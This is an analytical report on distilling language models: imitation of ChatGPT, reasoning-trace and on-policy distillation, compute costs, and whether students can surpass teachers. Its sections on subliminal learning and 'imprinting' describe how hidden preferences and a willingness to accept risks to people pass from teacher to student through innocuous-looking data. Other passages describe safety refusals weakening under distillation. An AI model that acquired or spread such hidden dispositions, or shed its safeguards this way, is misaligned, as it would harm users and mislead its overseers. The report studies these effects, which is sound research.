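The argument is weaker for a follower's best model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students with 7 billion parameters or more always did better with the larger teacher. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's flagships have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so they are much less likely to be too small for their teachers. A stronger teacher can also solve problems that weaker ones can't, which was its main advantage in Kajitsuka and colleagues' tests. When only the newest frontier model can solve a kind of problem, an older teacher can't provide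 correct solutions, even if its style suits the student well.

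## What students learn from a teacher's outputs and what they miss

Even a student model large enough to learn well from its teacher learns only from the teacher's outputs. Those outputs fully show some abilities, such as working through an algebra problem, but barely show others. Estimates of how much a student can gain from them rose sharply after 2023, mainly because developers began training on reasoning traces.

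### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and said the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of its quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims by training their own imitators from GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They used up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

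The same imitators did no better than the models they started from on benchmarks of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, while the imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT on a second try (83%). The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the imitator. In one example, the imitator gave a fluent but entirely wrong explanation of the difference between two reinforcement learning methods.

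Imitation worked much better when the researchers limited it to one skill. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers, starting from ten examples, and trained the student models on those alone. The table gives percentage scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
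| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The 6,000 answers probably included few of the facts on the test, so the students most likely improved by learning to give short answers from what they already knew. Format may also partly explain the losses from general conversations, because the conversations taught the models to write paragraphs and the test accepts only exact matches. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use the knowledge it got from pretraining, and that open developers should work on better base models.

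### A thousand reasoning traces

The 2023 conversations contained little worked reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. Google's Gemini wrote the traces, and a later version used DeepSeek's R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The student beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Some of its score came from a program that, during use, added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, which often made it find and fix a mistake. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. *LIMO* (2025) also relied on a small, carefully selected set of examples.

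Because a thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) infers that the ability to reason was already "latent in pretrained weights" and that the traces only brought it out. But *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that both projects started from an instruction-tuned model, which had probably been through reinforcement learning already.

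Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Qwen2.5-32B base model. They had R1 solve each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then trained the model on every solution, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. DeepSeek had trained the same base model on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, so the two students can be compared, though different teams tested them.

| Test | Base model | 920 examples | About 800,000 examples |
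|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 60.0 | 62.1 |

The first 920 examples brought about 80% of the gain on AIME and over 90% on the other two tests. The GPQA gain is the most informative because GPQA tests science, while all 920 problems were mathematics. R1's solutions could hardly have taught the student biology, so the training must have improved its use of knowledge already in the model. Part of the GPQA gain may come simply from learning to answer multiple-choice questions properly, which base models often fail to do. Memorised problems can't explain the improvement, since the student also went from 8.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025, an exam held after Qwen2.5 came out.

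The student wrote about 12 times as much per AIME problem as the base model and, like R1, often expressed doubt and tried another approach. When Hu and colleagues blocked words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", its scores fell only somewhat, and it expressed the same doubts in other ways. The student's new style came with a gain in ability, unlike that of the imitators in 2023. The researchers published a later version of the study in July 2026 as *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*

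### What the other 799,000 examples add

The Economist's article in Hindustan Times gives a result that seems to support using large data sets. A small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test, according to a study in the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The article doesn't name the study, the test or the model's size. The 31.2-point rise is smaller than the 44 points that Hu and colleagues got on AIME 2024 from 920 examples, though their student was much larger. A higher score alone doesn't show whether a student learned to solve new problems or just became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

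Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separate the two. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Accuracy here means the average, over a test's problems, of $p$, the chance that a model solves a problem in one try. Capability means the average chance that it solves a problem at least once in $k$ tries, usually with $k$ = 256. Accuracy can rise while capability falls. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one 40% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Its accuracy is 21% and its capability is nearly 100%. If training changes the two rates to 80% and 0.1%, accuracy rises to 40% and capability falls to 61%.

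The researchers compared three versions of a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters: the base model, DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples, and a student they trained themselves. They trained theirs only on problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, using up to four correct solutions to each from QwQ-32B. They wanted to pass on the teacher's way of reasoning without any new knowledge.

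This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its capability did not improve. Of 18 hard problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, the student never solved seven. DeepSeek's student failed to solve only two of the 18, and its capability on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 did not raise its capability. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends the range of problems a student can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

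The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The difference on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30. DeepSeek's student also saw at least 25 times as many examples, from a different teacher, so it may have learned both more mathematics and more of R1's way of reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* attributes the same kind of gain to new reasoning patterns. Under both explanations, though, a large, varied set of outputs can take a small student beyond its starting point.

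How much the extra examples seem to matter depends on the test. The 1.5B base model could already solve 97.2% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 256 attempts, so that test mostly measures how reliably a model solves problems already within its reach. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and Long, 2026) matched DeepSeek's 1.5B student on it with only 131,000 traces, partly by using the teacher's wrong answers. A frontier lab's newest skills are more like the hardest AIME problems, which the base model never solved. To learn those skills, a follower would probably need many more examples than s1 used.

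### Facts

A reasoning trace can show a method that works on thousands of problems, but a fact such as the year of a treaty helps with only a few questions, and the student learns it only if one of the teacher's outputs states it. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained far less text than a base model's pretraining data, and most of that text was reasoning steps rather than facts.

Training on unfamiliar facts can even do harm. Gudibande and colleagues repeat an argument by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that a student trained to reproduce answers it has no way of knowing learns to guess confidently. Their own evidence is old and comes from small models, so the Natural Questions scores are not a reliable measure of what a 2026 follower could absorb. General knowledge is also a poor use of budget for a follower that has to collect outputs through an API, since the web supplies most of it for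 free.

### Tasks unlike the training prompts

The 920-example student did well on science questions after training on mathematics, so some skills do carry over. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they did not carry over to a task that required long logical formulas in the strict syntax that automated solvers read. Every Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scored below Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's version scored 50.8% and Alibaba's scored 69.9%. The paper attributes the gap to how few formulas of this kind R1's examples contained.

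DeepSeek built the 32B student on Alibaba's base model, not the instruction-tuned one, so the student may never have had the skill it seems to have lost. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that distillation damaged the students, but it shows that 800,000 examples of good reasoning weren't enough to make up for missing practice. Science questions need the same habits as mathematics problems and can be answered in any written form, whereas a formula with one misplaced bracket fails.

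### Recovering from mistakes

On short questions, a student can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked each reasoning step in students' answers to medical exam questions. After distillation, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.2%, but its share of faulty steps also rose, from 22.8% to 30.6%. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) likewise found that many of its students' correct answers came after flawed reasoning traces.

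That matters more for coding agents, because a wrong step changes the files that every later step depends on. Suppose a student makes a serious mistake in 2% of its steps on a 100-step task. If it never recovers, it finishes 13% of such tasks. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it finishes 37%, and if it repairs 90% of them, it finishes 82%. Much of a good agent's advantage could therefore come from repairing its mistakes.

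The evidence on whether students learn to make those repairs is indirect. R1's traces include errors and places where it reconsiders, and Hu and colleagues' student learned to recheck its work. But a strong agent's recordings probably contain few of the student's typical mistakes, and a closed model's recordings usually leave out the reasoning behind its repairs. Raoof and colleagues' small coding agents scored low whichever teacher they had, though their size may explain much of that. Reinforcement learning lets a student practise on its own mistakes, so a follower would probably still need it to teach repairs, even with many recordings.

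### Traits that nobody asked for

Some things pass to the student without the developer wanting them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A developer instructs a teacher to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
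2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. The student trains on the numbers, without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. When someone asks for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

One hypothesis is that a model's tokens are entangled, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Two copies of the same model would share these links, while an unrelated model would have different ones. Consistent with this, most of the controlled evidence comes from students that share a base model with the teacher or closely resemble it.

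Nief and colleagues found further conditions for the effect. Their students learned through LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. The effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that came before the question. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% before training. Qwen and Gemma models showed the effect and Llama 3.1 did not. Cloud and colleagues' most reliable results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't publish, so outsiders can't check whether the same limits apply there.

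A follower that trains its own base model on Claude's answers wouldn't meet most of these conditions. However, Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a teacher's disposition can pass between different model families through ordinary answers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science and technical questions, none about safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They trained students on each set, then gave the students workplace decisions in which the more profitable choice could hurt someone.

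IBM's Granite model avoided the harmful choice 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. For a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of the effect. At these points, the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ordinary ones. Leaving these tokens out of training cut the gap between Granite's two results from 23.5 points to 9.5. The effect was weaker when the teachers were built on a Mistral model, and Granite then showed almost none. Tang and Yen made their teachers differ on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a commercial model's character a student would pick up by accident.

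### Refusals and other safeguards

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain" its safeguards against help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it gives no measurements. Experiments on other models suggest that whether a student model keeps its teacher's safeguards depends mostly on what the training data contain.

Safeguards carried over to the imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues studied in 2023. The models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because ChatGPT often declined offensive requests and they learned to do the same. Data sets of mathematics or code contain no such refusals, and training on them can weaken those a student already has. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made several model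 families more willing to comply with harmful requests, though it tested only LoRA training. In *DART* (2026), a student learned to reason about when demographic differences matter but did not learn the restraint that kept its teacher's answers safe.

Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models that had learned from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, toxic answers rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.3%, while stereotyped answers more than doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%. Privacy improved, and in one type of attack the models taught by a reasoning teacher leaked private information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-tuned ones.

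Tang and Yen found no consistent link between the teacher and how often the students refused harmful requests. But the teachers refused at nearly the same rate, so there was little difference to pass on. When safety training followed distillation, preference tuning made the students more cautious without removing the difference between them, while fine-tuning on safety examples made them less cautious.

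Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for the harvesting it describes, which concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. A developer that collects only such outputs gets few refusals to train on. Some safeguards can't be learned from a model's outputs, such as separate filters that screen requests before the model answers them. But Anthropic goes too far if it means that a distilled model has no protections, because its developer can do its own safety training. Testing the accused labs' models for refusals would show how safe they are, but not whether distillation was the cause.

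### Knowing what to ask

Unlike a disposition, a skill usually passes to a student only if the follower asks the teacher for it. The 2023 imitators improved on factual questions only after the researchers collected questions of that kind, and R1's students did poorly on formulas missing from their training examples. The campaigns that Anthropic alleges fit this pattern. The company describes tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability, and says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given.

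A teacher can help write the questions. ChatGPT turned ten examples into 6,000, but they were all of the same kind. To find new kinds, a follower needs other sources. Public benchmarks show where its model trails, customers complain about what it can't do, and shared conversations reveal uses its staff never considered. These sources reveal a skill only after someone outside the frontier lab has seen it. If a lab keeps an ability for internal use, or nobody has noticed that a released model has it, a follower wouldn't know to ask for it, even with unlimited access.

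## How developers distill their own flagships into cheaper models

The cheaper models that a company distills from its own flagship show what distillation can do with full access to the teacher. They also show more of the total cost, because the company has to pay for the teacher as well.

### Alibaba's Qwen3 models

Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, has eight models that can reason before they answer. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest ones went through four stages after pretraining:

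1. Alibaba fine-tuned them on worked answers, mostly from its earlier model QwQ-32B.
2. It used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the flagship's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. It fine-tuned them to answer either with or without a reasoning trace.
4. It used reinforcement learning again, on more than 20 kinds of general task.

The six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped all four stages. Alibaba first fine-tuned them on its larger models' answers. It then used on-policy distillation, in which either the 235-billion-parameter flagship or the 32-billion-parameter model scored each small model's own answers. Alibaba says this took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage process.

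Alibaba also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on its 8B model, using only mathematics and programming questions. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained on the teachers' answers. Scores are percentages.

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
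| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning would cost about $36,000 and the distillation $3,600. The comparison excludes the cost of training the teacher, and a longer or better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have scored higher. Distillation also raised the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. But an increase of only one problem out of 30 in each year's exam is weak evidence that the student gained new abilities.

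Full access probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. DeepSeek's 14B student, which learned only from R1's text, scored 44.5% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's 14B model scored 70.4%. Alibaba also had a better base model and a stronger teacher, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference. Alibaba used the same two steps for the small models in its next vision-language family, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

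### What the cheaper models give up

The next table compares the Qwen3 flagship with three of its students. Anyone can host these models and set their own price, so the table lists the number of parameters each model uses per token, which largely determines its running cost. The flagship and the 30B model are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token.

| | 235B flagship | 30B | 8B | 1.7B |
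|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token (billion) | 22 | 3 | 8 | 1.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 81.5 | 70.9 | 67.3 | 36.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 40.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.7 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 33.2 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 70.8 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 56.6 |
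| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 78.7 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 51.8 |

The 30B model needs about a seventh of the flagship's computing power per token. It matches the flagship on MATH-500 and comes close on tool use, but scores 11 points lower on AIME 2025 and seven points lower on INCLUDE. Customers would notice the difference mainly on difficult problems.

Although the 30B model uses fewer than half as many parameters per token as the 8B model, it also beats that model on every test except MATH-500, where their scores are almost equal. Its larger total number of parameters probably lets it store more knowledge, but they also take up more memory.

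SimpleQA tests factual recall more strictly than INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test, because it asks for short facts without offering any options. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives SimpleQA scores for base models from several developers. Xiaomi's model has 309 billion parameters and scored 20.6%, while Kimi K2, with 1,043 billion, scored 35.3%. Xiaomi's model was still four points ahead on MMLU-Pro, which requires more reasoning. Xiaomi attributes the weak recall to its model's smaller size. The two models also learned from different data, so this comparison isolates the effect of size less well than one within a model family.

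### What other developers have disclosed

Google uses teacher models both during and after pretraining. Gemma 3's post-training relies on distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, according to its technical report, as quoted in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Hugging Face infers that Gemma 4 was post-trained the same way, because its recipe looks similar. Google has also said that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from an older generation, learned from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

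NVIDIA builds its Minitron students by pruning the teacher, which means removing the parts that contribute least, and then distilling from the original model to recover lost performance. The student therefore keeps much of what the teacher learned in pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues report that distillation produced better Minitron, Gemma and Gemini models than ordinary pretraining would have, but they also cite a 2024 study that found the opposite.

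A developer can benefit from a teacher model without releasing it. Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 Maverick but did not release Behemoth. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

Less is certain about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anson Ho treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled, but he infers their size from how fast they run. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in about 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. He adds that the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, as the Qwen3 and SimpleQA results suggest. Anthropic's statement that frontier labs routinely distill their own models doesn't identify any model, so we can only infer that Haiku, its cheapest tier, learned from a larger Claude.

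### What on-policy distillation costs

In most of these cases the teacher is larger than the student, so its better pretraining may explain part of the gain. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab controlled for this by using a teacher and student with the same size and pretraining. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach the original base model.

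The student reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computing power. Even when trained on a single math problem about a limit, the student came close to the teacher's AIME score after 5,120 attempts.

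These results support the argument from the cost of search, although the saving exists only after someone has paid for the search.

In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab estimated the cost of raising a student's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70%. It had fine-tuned the student on 400,000 examples from QwQ-32B to reach 60%. It then compared two ways of continuing:

- Fine-tuning on about 1.6 million more examples would take an estimated $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations for the student, and $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ for a teacher to write the examples.
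- On-policy distillation took $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations for both models together.

On-policy distillation is about nine times cheaper than fine-tuning on the teacher's examples if those examples already exist, and about 30 times cheaper if the teacher still has to write them. These ratios exclude the initial stage of 400,000 examples, which both methods need. Including that stage lowers them to between three and four and a half. The fine-tuning cost is also extrapolated from earlier progress, since Thinking Machines Lab did not train on the extra examples.

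The actual teacher in this experiment was Qwen3-8B, which is no larger than the student and worked slightly better than the 32B model. Thinking Machines Lab calculated the compute as though it had used the 32B model.

### Training specialists and merging them

By 2026, many labs were also using on-policy distillation to build the flagships themselves. Reinforcement learning in one field often weakens a model in another. A lab can avoid much of this loss by training a separate specialist for each field and then distilling them all into one student, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi's report was the first to document the modern version, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The book lists nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

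Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure, which most of them developed at Xiaomi:

1. The lab fine-tunes a base model on examples from every field.
2. It makes a copy for each field and trains that copy with reinforcement learning, using whatever rewards suit the field.
3. It returns to the model from step 1, which becomes the student and writes answers to prompts from all the fields.
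4. For each answer, the specialist in that field computes the probability of every token, and the student moves towards the specialist's probabilities.

They tested this on a 30B Qwen3 base model with three specialists, in mathematics, following instructions and repairing software. For each field, they measured how much of the specialist's advantage the merged model gained:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{merged model} - \text{starting model}}{\text{specialist} - \text{starting model}}$$

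The last column of the table averages this over the fields and includes two tests that the table leaves out.

| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
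| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Adding together the specialists' parameter changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
| MOPD | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

MOPD came out slightly ahead. Its lead of 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified is eight problems out of 500, and the researchers ran that test only once. Other groups have found smaller differences. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which fine-tuning on the specialists' answers matched MOPD when well tuned, and directly merging the parameters recovered most of the gains.

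MOPD also doesn't clearly save computing power overall. The merged model reached its best software and instruction scores after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per field, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for reinforcement learning on all fields together. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 samples. The clearer advantage is that teams can train their specialists at the same time, and a failed run in one field doesn't force the others to start again.

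After merging, Xiaomi's full-size model, MiMo-V2-Flash, scored within about two points of its specialists, or slightly ahead of them, in mathematics, programming and tool use. It did less well at searching the web, scoring 45.4% on BrowseComp, up from 42.5% before merging but below the best teacher's 51.7%. Its creative-writing score fell by almost four points. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field is therefore too strong.

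Adding more specialists doesn't increase the computation needed for this last stage, because only one of them scores each answer. But they all have to be stored. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one 250-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the twelve would take up about six terabytes, too much for the accelerator chips to hold at once. The developers kept them in ordinary memory and loaded each one when it was needed.

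An earlier version of the student can also be the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%. Hugging Face says that GLM-5's developers likewise use an earlier checkpoint to restore skills that later training has weakened.

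In all these cases, the teacher is close to the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist as the teacher with Qwen3's 235B flagship, which is much better at mathematics. The student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, lower than before training. With a version of the method that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training broke down and the score dropped to almost zero. At the start of training, the flagship's token probabilities were about five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were.

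Yet the same flagship was an effective teacher for Alibaba's small models, probably because Alibaba had first fine-tuned them on its teachers' answers, which brought their probabilities closer to the teachers'. Ma and colleagues' student model, by contrast, had learned mathematics mainly from a public data set.

### When distillation is cheaper than ordinary training

A student's developer may have to pay for three things: training the student, running the teacher to get its token probabilities, and training the teacher. In a simplified version of the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use for pretraining, the number of operations per student is

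$$C = \underbrace{6N_S D_S}_{\text{train the student}} + \underbrace{2N_T D_S}_{\text{run the teacher}} + \underbrace{\frac{6N_T D_T}{k}}_{\text{train the teacher}}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the student's and teacher's numbers of parameters, $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens they train on, and $k$ is the number of students that share the teacher. The last term disappears if the teacher already exists.

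Suppose that a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 3 billion are each trained on 100 billion tokens, and that ordinary training would need 400 billion tokens, or $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, to make the student equally good. The table shows the compute per student, in units of $10^{21}$ operations.

| Students sharing the teacher | Train the student | Run the teacher | Share of training the teacher | Total |
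|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Ten | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.38 |
| Any number, teacher already exists | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 |

Distillation costs more than ordinary training for one student, but a quarter less for three and about 40% less for ten. If all ten students learn from the same text, the developer can also store and reuse the teacher's probabilities, which brings the total down to 0.84.

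The result depends on the assumption that ordinary training needs 400 billion tokens. If it needed only 200 billion, it would cost 1.2, and distillation would save nothing, even with a free teacher, unless the developer reused the stored probabilities.

Busbridge and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a single student from their fitted scaling law. When the computing power used to train the teacher is counted, ordinary training always gives the student a lower loss for the same total computing power. Distillation can be better when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a certain amount of student training, which is greater for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up, because with enough text it produces the best model of that size, while an imperfect teacher limits the student.

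A flagship is also not usually the most efficient teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute involved, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because running a large teacher over so much text takes a lot of compute. Their law doesn't cover the reasoning skills that Qwen3's students gained after pretraining, where the savings were larger and the teacher already existed.

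### What a cheap tier would lose without the next flagship

If a company never trained its next flagship, its cheap models would keep their abilities, and it could still use the old flagship to train new ones. But once those models had absorbed most of what the old flagship could offer, further progress would be slower and more expensive. In Alibaba's test on an 8B model, reinforcement learning used ten times as much compute as distillation and produced a score 10 points lower on AIME 2025. The gap may be wider for a model trained without any help from larger ones, since both versions in the test had first been trained on larger models' answers.

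A small model can still improve without a larger teacher. Ma and colleagues' 30B specialists gained about nine points on AIME and 15 on SWE-bench Verified from reinforcement learning alone, although their first fine-tuning had used text from other models, including a 120B OpenAI model. The researchers then trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the merged model and merged again, which raised the share of the original gap closed from 94% to 99%.

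The company would lose most on problems that its small models almost never solve, because a larger model might have found solutions they could learn from. It would lose less in factual recall, which depends more on a model's size than on its teacher.

The company could also train a medium-sized teacher just for its cheap models. In the worked example, ten students would then cost 1.38 units each, compared with 1.20 if other uses of a flagship had already covered its training cost. A company with only one cheap model would pay 3.00 units for it and would do better to train it in the ordinary way. An outside lab that learns from another company's flagship avoids the cost of training a teacher only as long as someone else keeps paying it.

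## Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected that a student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model". He still expects some follower labs to overtake their teachers, because people build the models, and hardworking teams will find other ways to improve them.

Whether Xu is right about the models depends on what "more capable" means. A student could have a lower loss than its teacher, meaning it better predicts text that neither of them wrote. It could score higher on one task, such as competition mathematics. Or it could have broader ability, matching the teacher at nearly everything people use it for and beating it at some of it. Experiments, mostly with small models, have produced students with lower losses and students with higher scores on particular tasks. There is much less evidence of students with broader ability, which a follower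 would need to take the lead.

### Averaging out random mistakes

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If a developer asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is right whenever at least three attempts are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

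A student that learned to give the majority answer would be right about 68% of the time, more often than its teacher is on a single attempt. This works only if the teacher's mistakes are random. The next table compares three teachers that are each right 60% of the time on average. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| How often the teacher is right | One attempt | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
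|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every question | 60 | 68 | 85 |
| 80% on half of the questions, 40% on the rest | 60 | 63 | 58 |
| Always on 60% of the questions, never on the rest | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Voting favors the teacher's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. In the second row, a majority vote over 25 attempts is right only 15% of the time on the harder questions, which cancels out the gain on the easier ones. In the third row, the attempts all share the same errors, so voting changes nothing.

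A student can learn its teacher's majority answer without anyone tallying the answers. If it trains on many of the teacher's answers, it learns how common each one is. Running it at a very low temperature then makes it choose the most common one almost every time.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess. The researchers trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, all by players rated below a certain limit. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

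At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent usually scores about 93%, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, probably ones where many weak players blunder but not all in the same way.

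Zhang and colleagues also proved that the low temperature was necessary in their setting. A student that copies $k$ equally represented players perfectly, and samples its moves at the normal temperature, plays like a randomly chosen one of them at each move. Its average result $R$ is

$$R(\text{student}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

An average can't exceed the highest number in it. This is the clearest case in which Xu's claim holds, and it assumes unlimited data and a student that learns from no other source.

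The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think stronger players vary less in their choices, so fewer of their mistakes cancel out. In positions that came up often enough to compare, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. The researchers also caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

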